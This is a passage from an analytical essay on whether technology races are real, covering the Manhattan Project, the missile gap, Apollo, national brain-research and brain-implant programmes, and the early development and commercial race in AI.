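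Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing as he wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan was also better designed than Szilard's because it worked through a handful of editors, so no laboratory had to trust all the others.

Withholding nuclear research from journals had one serious flaw, because readers could notice the missing articles. According to Scientific Russia's profile of the physicist Georgy Flerov, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he looked through foreign journals in 1942 while serving in the Red Army and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin.

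### Was Germany a rival?

Germany had a nuclear programme. The historian Mark Walker describes a few dozen scientists who, from 1939 to 1941, worked on separating uranium and experimented with model reactors. Progress was modest, but Germany was winning the war and didn't seem to need a new weapon. By the summer of 1942, the German and American projects had achieved similar results.

The German and American programs diverged at that point. The German army had decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and had handed it to a civilian council. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this meeting as the end of the idea of a German bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Speer's later recollection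 that production would have taken at least two years even with the fullest support. Germany continued reactor research on a modest scale. That summer the Americans decided to move from research to production.

Historians have disagreed about what the Germans were trying to do. *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 1990) argues that they had a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. The museum says the Germans never seriously considered plutonium, but Walker describes a diagram Heisenberg showed to political leaders, with plutonium and uranium-235 both marked as explosives, which is hard to explain if they weren't working on a weapon. So the United States had a rival in research until 1942, but never in production.

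Scientists on both sides cited the possibility of an enemy bomb to win support for their own work. Heisenberg argued that Germany should continue its research because the Americans were probably working on a bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago, warned his superiors that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this, and assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. That assumption was cautious, and it also helped his case for a larger programme.

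British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress. Its agents could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for a secret weapons project, and they saw no factories large enough to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wouldn't rely on this. In January 1944 he wrote that the Allies had to explain away every report of German interest before they could disregard the danger. By June the war secretary, Henry Stimson, was telling members of Congress about the race in the past tense. In November an Allied mission read captured papers, questioned scientists, and found that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves seems to have accepted this fully only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their equipment.

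His caution is understandable, because a German bomb would have done so much harm. But it set a standard of proof that almost no intelligence could meet, because if an agency reported that it had found no factory, somebody could always answer that the factory was well hidden.

The size of the American plants was a simpler clue. Frisch and Peierls had expected the separation plant to be small enough to escape notice, but the American plants were enormous, and Germany, short of labour and under constant bombing, could hardly have built their equivalent unseen. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, drew this conclusion from what he could see around him, as every scientist there could have done.

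### Why the work continued

Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944. The Independent says he overheard an American general remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When it became clear late that year that there was no German bomb, he no longer had a reason to be at Los Alamos, and he left before Christmas. He was the only scientist who resigned on those grounds.

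Rotblat didn't explain himself publicly for four decades. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he gives the reasons that colleagues had offered for staying. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some wanted to wait for the test before discussing how to use the bomb, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers.

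Officials had further reasons, since Japan was still fighting and the government had spent most of $2 billion. The change of target mattered because Japan had no prospect of building a bomb that would need to be deterred. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific adviser, had told the president in 1943 that using the bomb against Japan would call for a different emphasis. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 others signed a petition asking the government not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused terms of surrender. The petition never reached President Truman, who ordered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

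### The Soviet bomb

Stalin started a small nuclear programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his own scientists and by spies' reports on British and American work. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, still trying to get more support. Three days later, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (Merkulov, 1944) reported on the state security service's continuing efforts to find out about uranium research abroad.

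The Soviet bomb project became a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The bomb closely copied the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It would almost certainly have had a bomb in the early 1950s without the stolen designs, because its scientists were very good and it still had to obtain uranium ore and build reactors itself.

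The United States thus got a nuclear rival largely because of its own programme. Stalin had learned of that programme despite the secrecy that, from 1940 onwards, kept it hidden from most of Congress and the American public.

### Did belief in a race bring the bomb forward?

Haydn Belfield, who studies threats to humanity's survival, thinks the scientists made a tragic mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) published a version of his argument under the heading of the "nonexistent Nazi bomb". He argues that leading physicists lobbied for the Manhattan Project and worked on it because they believed they were racing Hitler, but there was no such race after 1942. Without their efforts, the United States wouldn't have made such an expensive attempt during the war and would have found it hard to justify one afterwards. The mistaken belief therefore mainly brought nuclear weapons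 forward, perhaps by a decade. Belfield suggests that if they had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the world might have had a better chance of agreeing to control them.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable until the summer of 1942, because Germany had discovered fission, had excellent physicists and was about as far along as the Americans. Belfield himself says the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. Even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a good reason to begin. The mistake was to continue at full speed after British intelligence had reported that the German work was making no real progress. The Americans spent most of the money after the German decision.

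The estimate of a decade is much weaker. Belfield thinks the US government couldn't have justified spending 0.4% of GDP on a bomb in peacetime, but it spent the same share on going to the Moon in the 1960s. Once the Cold War had started, a president who feared a Soviet bomb would surely have found the money. The physics was public, and scientists in at least five countries understood it. A delay of several years seems likely, but nobody can say whether it would have been three years or ten.

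Whether a delay would have helped is also uncertain. If the first bombs had been ready around 1950, they would have arrived during the Korean War, possibly with both sides close to having them and with no Hiroshima to show what they did to a city. With a longer delay, Stalin might have been gone, as Belfield hopes. The argument shows that belief in a rival can speed up a weapon's development even after the rival has dropped out, but it can't show that slower development would have made the world safer.

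### Sputnik and the missile gap

Belfield's other main example leads into the space race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. A month later an expert committee warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. The US Air Force and the CIA expected it to have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1960, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

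The gap was in America's favour. A secret estimate in 1961 found four Soviet missiles of this kind, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The army and navy had doubted the higher estimates of Soviet missiles, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, officials sidelined them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Such a bluff can gain a government some respect for a while, but its rival may believe it and build more missiles.

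Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy before leaking the Pentagon Papers, had been sure he was helping to prevent a surprise attack. The new estimate made him doubt that the Soviet Union had ever wanted to launch one, since it had passed up its only chance to get ahead. The Bulletin lists him among those who later called their part in such work the greatest mistake of their lives.

Belfield thinks the scare brought the build-up of long-range missiles forward by around five years. Some of the build-up would have happened anyway, because the United States had made its first such missile a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The scare had more effect on the number of missiles it built. As with the bomb, correcting the error didn't reverse the policy. The United States knew by the end of 1961 that it was well ahead, but it went on to deploy about a thousand missiles of a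 newer type.

Belfield adds two further cases. In the mid-1950s the United States expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers, partly because it feared a Soviet fleet of hundreds. The Soviet Union had about 30 bombers of the type that worried American analysts, and those bombers couldn't reach the United States. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme, at least partly because it assumed that the United States was secretly breaking the treaty banning them. The United States had closed its programme. The four mistaken races are a good warning, but Belfield picked them because they were mistaken, so they don't show how often governments make this error. He also mentions an error in the other direction, the American forecast that a Soviet bomb would take ten years.

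### Kennedy chooses a finishing line

Unlike the missile gap, which concerned weapons, Apollo was mostly about prestige. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy, now president, sent his vice-president a memo asking whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union in any space project.

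The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun answered that the Soviet Union could probably win any contest within reach of its existing rockets, such as putting a small laboratory into orbit. A Moon landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country had, so both would start from roughly the same place. Kennedy proposed the landing to Congress on 25 May, with a deadline of the end of the decade.

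Apollo began when the US government, which was losing one contest with the Soviet Union, picked another that it thought it could win. In most technology races, the prize exists first and attracts the competitors. Engineers could already list most of the steps needed to reach the Moon when the program started. In a private meeting recorded in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he wasn't that interested in space for its own sake and that the point of spending so much was to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon.

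Ten months later, on 20 September 1963, Kennedy asked at the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be a national competition, and suggested a joint expedition instead. By then Apollo was expensive and under attack in Congress, and relations with Moscow had improved since the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev didn't take up the offer, though his son later said his father had been coming round to it. Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with a communist country without congressional consent. Kennedy died that November, and nobody knows how serious the proposal was.

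When Kennedy proposed going to the Moon together, the Soviet Union was not yet trying to land there. Soviet leaders approved a landing programme only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress. Competing design bureaus divided the work and the money. The giant N1 rocket failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. The government kept the programme secret and, after losing, let people believe it had never tried to land there. Journalists and engineers began to describe the programme openly in 1989.

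The United States was not in a race to the Moon when it claimed to be in 1961, but it was by late 1964, partly because of that claim. Americans still feared losing in 1968. That December, NASA successfully sent Apollo 8 to the Moon on the first crewed flight of its largest rocket, a risk it took partly because the CIA had reported that a Soviet crew might soon fly around the Moon.

### The deaths of 1967

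The American and Soviet space programmes had fatal accidents within three months of each other. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the first Apollo capsule due to carry a crew killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad.

NASA's review board could not determine for certain what ignited the fire, but it found many problems. Technicians had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fiercely. The cabin contained a lot of flammable material, its wiring was vulnerable, and the crew couldn't open the hatch quickly. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. The board also criticised poor design and workmanship. When the manufacturer delivered the capsule, 113 significant engineering orders were unfinished.

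Unfinished work on that scale suggests haste. The board's findings were about engineering and management rather than Kennedy's deadline, but Gene Kranz, a flight director, later said that the team had been too eager to keep to the schedule. Haste can't explain everything, though. NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier capsules, because it made them lighter and simpler, and none of those flights had a fatal fire.

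On 24 April Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new Soviet spacecraft, hit the ground. The main parachute had stuck in its container and the reserve had tangled. The Soviet commission's technical explanation was that the small parachute meant to pull out the main one hadn't pulled hard enough. Events before the launch are stronger evidence of haste. All three uncrewed test missions of the new craft had gone badly wrong, one of them in an explosion on the launch pad, and officials still put a man aboard the next flight. Several people who worked on the programme later recalled political pressure for a success in space.

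In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams gain speed by giving up safety, but in 1967 the shortcuts led to delays as well as deaths. NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months after the fire, while engineers redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin air used on the launch pad. Soviet cosmonauts waited 18 months to fly again. NASA still met the deadline, which suggests that it had time to take some of these precautions earlier.

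### The two programmes compared

The costs in this table come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build an atomic bomb | Land Americans on the Moon and bring them back |
| Rival | Germany, in research only, until mid-1942 | The Soviet Union, which approved a landing in 1964 |
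| Cost in 2008 dollars | About $22 billion over 5 years | About $98 billion over 14 years |
| Peak share of the economy | 0.4% of GDP | 0.4% of GDP |
| Secrecy | Almost total | Public in America, secret in the Soviet Union |
| Effect on safety | Little concern for the environment, and danger to workers | Three deaths in the Apollo 1 fire; Komarov's on the Soviet side |
| What ended it | Japan's surrender, then a civilian agency in 1946 | The landing in 1969, then falling budgets, with a last landing in 1972 |

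The two programmes took equal shares of GDP but got their money in very different ways. Congress debated Apollo every year, but knew so little about the Manhattan Project that, according to the Congressional Research Service, its leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, and by 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion. (A note in Stine's report gives 1946 as the peak year, but spending was highest in 1944, which fits the 0.4% figure.) Secrecy made the project easier to continue, because nobody outside it could ask whether Germany was still a threat.

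The safety record of the Manhattan Project is harder to blame on competition. Before the first test, physicists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and calculated that it couldn't, so they examined the worst possibility despite the hurry. Two of their colleagues later died after accidents with the same piece of plutonium, but both accidents happened when there was no enemy left to beat. The first was in August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, and the second was in May 1946.

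Judged by the four questions, the Manhattan Project was a race for about two years. The prize was real, since a German monopoly on the bomb could have decided the war, although the American monopoly lasted only four years. Frisch and Peierls had made the path to a bomb visible in 1940. Germany was a plausible rival until the middle of 1942. Groves and his superiors acted as if it still were after that, and when Germany was defeated they continued without needing a rival. The danger to the public was greater than in any ordinary race, because it came chiefly from the bomb working as intended. In the arms race that followed, the United States and the Soviet Union were real rivals.

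Apollo does better on the question about the path and worse on the one about the prize. Being first on the Moon is permanent, but it gave the United States nothing that the Soviet Union had to fear. The Soviet Union started three years late and was never very close to a landing. Hurrying probably did make the work less safe, but it endangered almost only the crews and the people working on the rockets. The contest was unusually easy to end because the Soviet Union could lose, deny that it had taken part and suffer only embarrassment, and because American politicians saw little reason to keep paying once their country had won.

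## Are countries already racing in brain research?

President Obama invoked the Space Race in 2013 when he asked Congress for a 1960s level of research spending, but he didn't name a rival. The White House promoted the BRAIN Initiative as a way to treat Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and brain injuries. It also quoted his claim that every dollar spent on mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the economy.

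The comparison with Apollo made a modest programme sound like a national mission. The initiative began with about $100 million a year, while an effort on Apollo's scale would have cost several hundred times as much. The military was involved from the start. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in the first year, more than either of the two civilian agencies that contributed. It mainly wanted to help soldiers with brain injuries, post-traumatic stress and memory loss, although the tools it hoped for included "a new generation of information processing systems".

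### Three national projects

| | BRAIN Initiative (US) | Human Brain Project (EU) | China Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | From 2013 | 2013 to 2023 | Approved in 2016, for 15 years |
| Main aim | Tools for recording and mapping brain circuits | A computer model of the brain, later shared research tools | Understanding the brain, treating its diseases and building brain-inspired machines |
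| Budget | About $6 billion planned | About €600 million | About $1 billion expected |
| Results | Better recording tools, catalogues of cell types, and help with the fruit fly wiring map | Brain atlases and a shared computing platform | New institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, but spending that outsiders find hard to trace |

The American and Chinese budget figures come from Kosal and Putney (2023). They counted $1.9 billion in American grants up to that point, of which about $21 million, or 1%, went directly to brain-computer interfaces.

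Europe's project changed the most, but competition with the Americans had little to do with it. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its management and its narrow focus. Henry Markram lost control of it the following year. The project turned towards databases and software for other scientists, and ended without a working model of a human brain.

Rivalry probably mattered more in China, where scientists used it to argue for funding. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes how leading Chinese researchers pointed to foreign brain projects in 2016 while urging the state to support their own. Foreign competition may have made the Chinese effort larger, but it didn't start it, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already begun in 2012 a ten-year project to map brain connections, before the American and European announcements.

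The countries also kept sharing data. Fudan University in Shanghai built a large brain database that drew on the American Human Connectome Project and the UK Biobank. A government that feared a rival's use of such data would have restricted access to it.

### China's plan to join AI and brain science

Hannas and colleagues, writing for the Georgetown research centre CSET, read technical papers, government plans and institute websites in Chinese and English, and surveyed Chinese scientists. They focused mainly on what they called "strong" brain-inspired AI, in which researchers run mathematical descriptions of what nerve cells do on a computer, rather than the weaker kind, which uses the brain only as a metaphor.

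In January 2016 three scientists wrote that the goal was to "eventually reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". Another group predicted in 2019 that within 20 years, machines built much like brains would far outperform brains. The Chinese government also seemed to consider the field important. Its science plan of July 2016 ranked brain science and brain-inspired research fourth among its major projects and did not list AI separately. A year later, China's national AI plan called for a "first-mover advantage" and named brain-inspired intelligence as one of the areas targeted for breakthroughs.

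Hannas and colleagues concluded that the effort was genuine but found no sign of an imminent breakthrough to artificial general intelligence. That is a sensible reading, because scientists who want funding have good reason to promise a great deal. Even Mu-ming Poo, the neuroscientist leading much of this work, compared brain science with physics at the start of the twentieth century. Christof Koch, an American neuroscientist who reviewed the study, thought the Academy's mapping project had so far produced "only modest new scientific insights". Hannas and colleagues also couldn't establish how much China was spending, because many agencies and local governments shared the cost.

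Almost all the scientists who answered the survey wanted international agreements to keep advanced AI safe, so they didn't sound like people in an all-out race.

The scientific case for this approach has weakened since 2020. In 2016 its supporters complained that ordinary machine learning needed huge amounts of labelled data and couldn't carry a skill from one task to another. Large language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text and handle many kinds of task, without copying the brain in detail. The complaint about energy use has held up better, since a brain runs on about 25 watts. One Chinese group had expected major breakthroughs in brain-like computers and brain-inspired AI by 2025, but the most prominent Chinese success since then has been an implant that helps people close a hand.

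### How a brain-computer interface works

Nerve cells signal to one another with small electrical pulses, which electrodes can detect. A computer removes noise from the signal and passes it to a decoder, a program trained to match the user's signals to commands. During training, a paralysed person might repeatedly try to close a hand while the decoder records the pattern. When the pattern appears again, the decoder closes a robotic glove or clicks a mouse.

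Some devices also send signals into the brain. This is harder than reading signals from it, because a decoder can learn from examples even if no one understands the brain's code, while sending a precise message requires knowing which cells to stimulate and how.

The main choice in designing an interface is where to put the electrodes. A headset needs no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal, and blinking or moving the head corrupts it. According to a Chinese review that Hannas and colleagues cite, the fastest headset system on record in 2017 managed 6.3 bits per second. Picking one of 26 letters takes about 4.7 bits, so a perfect user could have typed about 1.3 letters a second. Electrodes inside the brain can pick up signals from single cells, but they require surgery, and scar tissue gradually weakens the signal. Devices that rest on the brain's surface fall between the two.

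The decoder works the same way whatever device it controls. According to Kosal and Putney, a paralysed woman used a brain-computer interface to fly a simulated F-35 fighter in 2015. The same technology might let soldiers steer drones or communicate silently, or alert a commander when a pilot is losing concentration. Platt (2026) reports in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* that DARPA put $65 million into a two-way interface, starting in 2016.

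The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno described military interest in brain research in his 2006 book *Mind Wars*. He preferred that universities do such research openly, because the likely alternative was that security agencies would do it in secret. Openness makes abuses easier to notice, but it also makes the results available to every other army.

Kosal and Putney also describe a danger to armies from brain interfaces they did not buy. In a scenario set in 2040, one country's drone pilots use secure military headsets at work but have ordinary civilian implants for mood and concentration. The enemy hacks the implants during a battle and makes the pilots drowsy and sick.

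Current devices are a long way from all this. Controlling even a slow cursor can change the life of somebody who can't move or speak. For a healthy pilot, an implant would have to work enough better than hands to justify brain surgery, and no interface has come close. For now, armies have more use for headsets, although they are the least accurate kind of interface.

### Which country would use them first?

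Kosal and Putney tried to predict whether the United States or China would be first to adopt brain-computer interfaces widely, for both civilian and military use. They found advantages on both sides. The United States had more public money for brain research and about 5,000 more patents, and North America earned around 40% of the industry's worldwide revenue. China had a brain project whose goals matched those of its army, a government that could order people to use a technology, and a population that seemed less worried about sharing personal data. It also had nearly 300,000 research monkeys in breeding colonies, compared with about 40,000 in the United States.

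To decide between the two, Kosal and Putney looked at who was already using the devices. Chinese state-owned power and railway companies had reported putting headsets on workers to check that they were awake and paying attention. Kosal and Putney found no similar reports from America and concluded that China would probably be first.

Some of this evidence is weak. A company that makes its drivers wear headsets has shown its power over them, but this is little evidence that anyone will accept an implant. The cultural scores come partly from surveys of IBM employees, and other researchers had tested them on technologies such as mobile phones. The supply of monkeys is a better indicator, because companies test implants on monkeys before testing them on people. The United States had been importing 60% to 80% of its research monkeys from China, and China stopped exporting them in 2020. Kosal and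 Putney warn that better information about Chinese research could change their conclusion.

### The contest over implants in 2026

In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved a brain implant called NEO for commercial sale. The Shanghai company Neuracle developed it with Tsinghua University for people with spinal injuries in the neck. It is the size of a coin, and its eight sensors rest on the membrane around the brain. When the patient tries to grasp something, a robotic glove closes the hand.

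Platt thinks the billing code that China's health insurance authority gave the device within 48 hours of its approval mattered more than the approval itself. The authority could do this because it had set up a pricing category for such implants before there was one to sell. American companies have no equivalent. Platt says China's fast-track review takes 180 days on average, while the best American case takes just over 300, after which a company still has to persuade insurers to pay.

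Whether NEO was the first approved brain-computer interface depends on how the term is defined. Since 2013, American doctors have been able to prescribe an epilepsy implant that reads brain activity and stimulates the brain when it detects a seizure. NEO was the first implant to turn a paralysed person's intentions into movement outside a clinical trial.

American companies have more money and more ambitious devices. Neuralink raised $600 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $9 billion. Synchron, which reaches the brain through a blood vessel, raised $200 million that November. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Merge Labs raised $252 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without an implant. It grew out of a non-profit that the BRAIN Initiative, a public programme meant to find treatments, had helped to support.

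On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that usually comes before a request for approval. More than 30 people had already received its implant. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that even a successful trial wouldn't automatically allow Neuralink to sell the device.

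The same week, China's industry ministry announced a new group to work on technical standards for interfaces, according to The News International. Amar Ujala's *बदलता भविष्य* reports that China also chairs the international subcommittee on such standards. Standards could give China a longer-lasting advantage than one early approval, because companies everywhere might have to design their products to meet them.

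Chinese investment is growing fast, though sources disagree about the amount. Platt says Chinese interface companies raised 6.47 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while il Giornale's *Interfacce cervello-computer* gives a figure of just over 4.6 billion. Even the lower figure is about three times the 1.5 billion Platt gives for all of 2025.

Most accounts still describe China as behind. Hindustan Times' *China wants to get inside your head* calls it "eager to catch up", and il Giornale says Chinese companies might need years or even decades to overtake Neuralink and its American competitors. China has been quicker to bring a simple device to patients, but the United States leads in the harder engineering.

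### The commission's warning

NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (September 2026) makes the strongest official case that America is losing the race. The commission describes China as becoming "the new global leader". It says that at least six American agencies fund or regulate interfaces without a common plan, that Medicare doesn't cover implants, and that funding for the BRAIN Initiative has fallen by about half in three years. It wants a national coordination office, shared databases and quicker clinical trials.

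The commission has an interest in presenting brain research as a contest. Congress set it up to study what biotechnology means for defence, and its legal authority runs out on 31 December 2026. In its September newsletter, NSCEB (2026) told supporters that it felt a greater "sense of urgency" than ever, and said that 26 provisions based on its recommendations had become law. Most of its recommendations for interfaces come from its own papers of April 2025 and January 2026, so it had made them before China approved the implant. In April 2025 it told Congress that America had three years to act if it wanted to remain competitive in biotechnology, as AFCEA's *Biotechnology Commission Recommends Rapid Research and Development Investment* reported.

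Many of the commission's complaints are reasonable, despite its interest in the matter. For example, patients don't benefit when six agencies fail to talk to each other. But some of its evidence is poor. To show that regulation is slow, NSCEB says new treatments for neurological conditions take 11.1 years on average to win approval and have a 5.9% chance of being approved, but the source it cites is about developing drugs. For implants, the commission itself gives a review time of 12 to 18 months after a company applies.

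Its military claims are also poorly supported. The commission says countries could use interfaces to control swarms of drones "at the speed of thought", citing a 2019 magazine article and a Red Cross blog post. It expects brain data to provide "enormous advantages" for AI, but doesn't explain how. NEO's eight sensors mostly pick up signals about moving a hand. Such recordings are useful for building a better glove, but it is hard to see how they would improve a language model.

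Bettelheim adds that trials are limited by a shortage of participants, who must have severe disabilities but still be healthy enough for brain surgery. Extra money can't do much to ease that shortage.

### The four questions

Brain mapping, implants and brain-inspired AI get different answers to the four questions for identifying a race.

| | Lasting prize for being first? | Real rival? | Visible path? | Does hurrying cost safety? |
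|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mapping | Mostly scientific credit | Yes | Yes for small brains, partly for large ones | Very little |
| Implants | A lead in a medical market | Yes | Yes, for restoring movement and speech | Yes, for patients |
| Brain-inspired AI | Possibly enormous | Yes, in stated ambitions | No | Possibly for everyone |

Countries aren't racing to map the brain, because scientists usually publish their maps and other countries can use them right away. Poo hoped that Chinese scientists would lead an international mapping project, which would require foreign partners. That could change if a government came to believe that a map would reveal how the cortex learns and decided to keep it secret.

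Brain implants are the closest to a race, but the competition is commercial. Companies hurry because early approval brings customers and investors, yet coming second isn't ruinous. Neuracle's approval didn't stop Neuralink from starting its trial, and *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China approved several other devices the same year. The companies also aren't neatly divided by country. Synchron's investors include Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and an Australian government fund, and the German company CorTec is seeking approval in the United States.

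Patients are the people most at risk from haste. NSCEB says many implants fail after the first year, often because the signal fades or the battery runs down, and removing or replacing one may mean another operation. The commission wants a single ethics review for trials at several hospitals, which could save months without making anyone less safe. It also wants the FDA to be more selective about when it halts early trials. This may be sensible too, but whether China is moving faster has no bearing on whether a particular implant is safe.

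A bad implant can injure its user, and a badly secured one can expose the user's thoughts or moods. These harms are serious, but they don't threaten people without implants. The contest could become a race towards a catastrophic capability only if implants made healthy soldiers much more effective or brain recordings produced a large advance in AI. Neither has happened, and a device that opens and closes a glove is weak evidence that either will happen soon.

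The prize for brain-inspired AI could be far larger than any medical market, and Chinese scientists have written that they want machines more intelligent than people. But nobody can yet list the steps that remain. If researchers worked out how the cortex learns, the path might become clear quickly, and the public would have much more to fear from haste than it does with implants.

The American government doesn't behave as if it were in a race in any of the three fields. It let funding for its main brain programme fall by half during the years when China was said to be overtaking the United States. The Commerce Department first suggested export controls on brain-computer interfaces in 2018 and hadn't finished the rule by August 2026.

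## Has artificial intelligence followed this path, and do the comparisons fit it?

American leaders have let funding for brain research fall, but they often talk about winning a race in artificial intelligence. The research that led to today's AI began as harmlessly as brain research did. Most of the researchers wanted better video games, photo searches or translations.

### The research behind today's AI

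People who bought video games paid to develop the equipment that AI would later need. In the 1990s companies such as Nvidia began to make graphics chips for games. A game has to work out the colour of every point on a screen dozens of times a second, so these chips do many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network takes much the same arithmetic. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use its chips for other calculations, and in 2009 a Stanford group reported that some training ran up to 70 times faster on them than on an ordinary processor.

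Image recognition research contributed data and a common test. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs labelled by online workers. In a yearly contest that followed, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for gaming. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the Toronto network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time and the runner-up missed it 26.2% of the time.

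Networks of this kind dated from the 1980s. This one did so much better because its makers could train it on ImageNet's photographs using the gamers' chips. Somebody else would probably have done the same soon, since a Swiss group had won a traffic-sign recognition contest the year before with similar networks on the same sort of chip.

The next advance came from translation. Around 2014, translation programs based on neural networks encoded each sentence as a single list of numbers before translating it, and they lost details from long sentences. Researchers in Montreal let the program refer back to the original sentence and give more weight to the words most relevant to the next word of the translation, a method they called attention. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, a design built around attention, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier programs processed a sentence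 word by word, but a transformer can compare all the words at once during training, which suits graphics chips. The team tested it mainly on translating English into German and French.

Google published the design, so anybody could use it. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) describes the worldwide spread of such systems since 2017 as "rapid and irreversible".

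A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. OpenAI trained a transformer to do this in 2018, with 117 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. Its GPT-3 model of 2020 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code, although nobody had trained it separately for each task. The same year, OpenAI researchers published a rule for how a model's prediction error *L* falls as its number of parameters *N* grows, provided that it has enough data and training:

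L ∝ N^(−0.076).

A model ten times as large would have 10^(−0.076), or about 84%, of the error. Later research changed the advice on how much data a model of a given size needs, but companies could still estimate how much a bigger computer would improve their models. Levin and Maas listed the ability to make such estimates as one sign of a runway. However, the rule predicts only how well a model guesses words, not which abilities will come with fewer errors or whether a large enough model would amount to AGI.

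AI therefore fits the first half of the brain-race idea quite well. A committee that reviewed the transformer paper in 2017 would have seen a better translation program. But some of the people who combined such advances wanted general intelligence from the start. The founders of DeepMind, a London company, said so in 2010, and OpenAI's founders said so in 2015. Nobody had to discover afterwards, as the nuclear physicists did, that the research could lead to something far more powerful than its first uses.

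### When companies and governments began to race

Companies were competing for researchers long before they talked about a race in public. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid against one another for a firm made up of the three Toronto researchers. Google won with a bid of $44 million. OpenAI began as a non-profit partly because its founders didn't want Google to control AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead, because a race late in AGI's development might leave no time for safety.

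Public language changed soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, Microsoft announced that it would invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. On 7 February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, introduced a search engine that used OpenAI's technology and said, "The race starts today." Two years later, OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project at the White House and said they intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

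China's government called for a first-mover advantage in AI in 2017. The American government started a national AI initiative in 2019, but took its first big step against a rival in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT came out a month later, so the American government was acting on a rivalry before most voters had heard of the technology.

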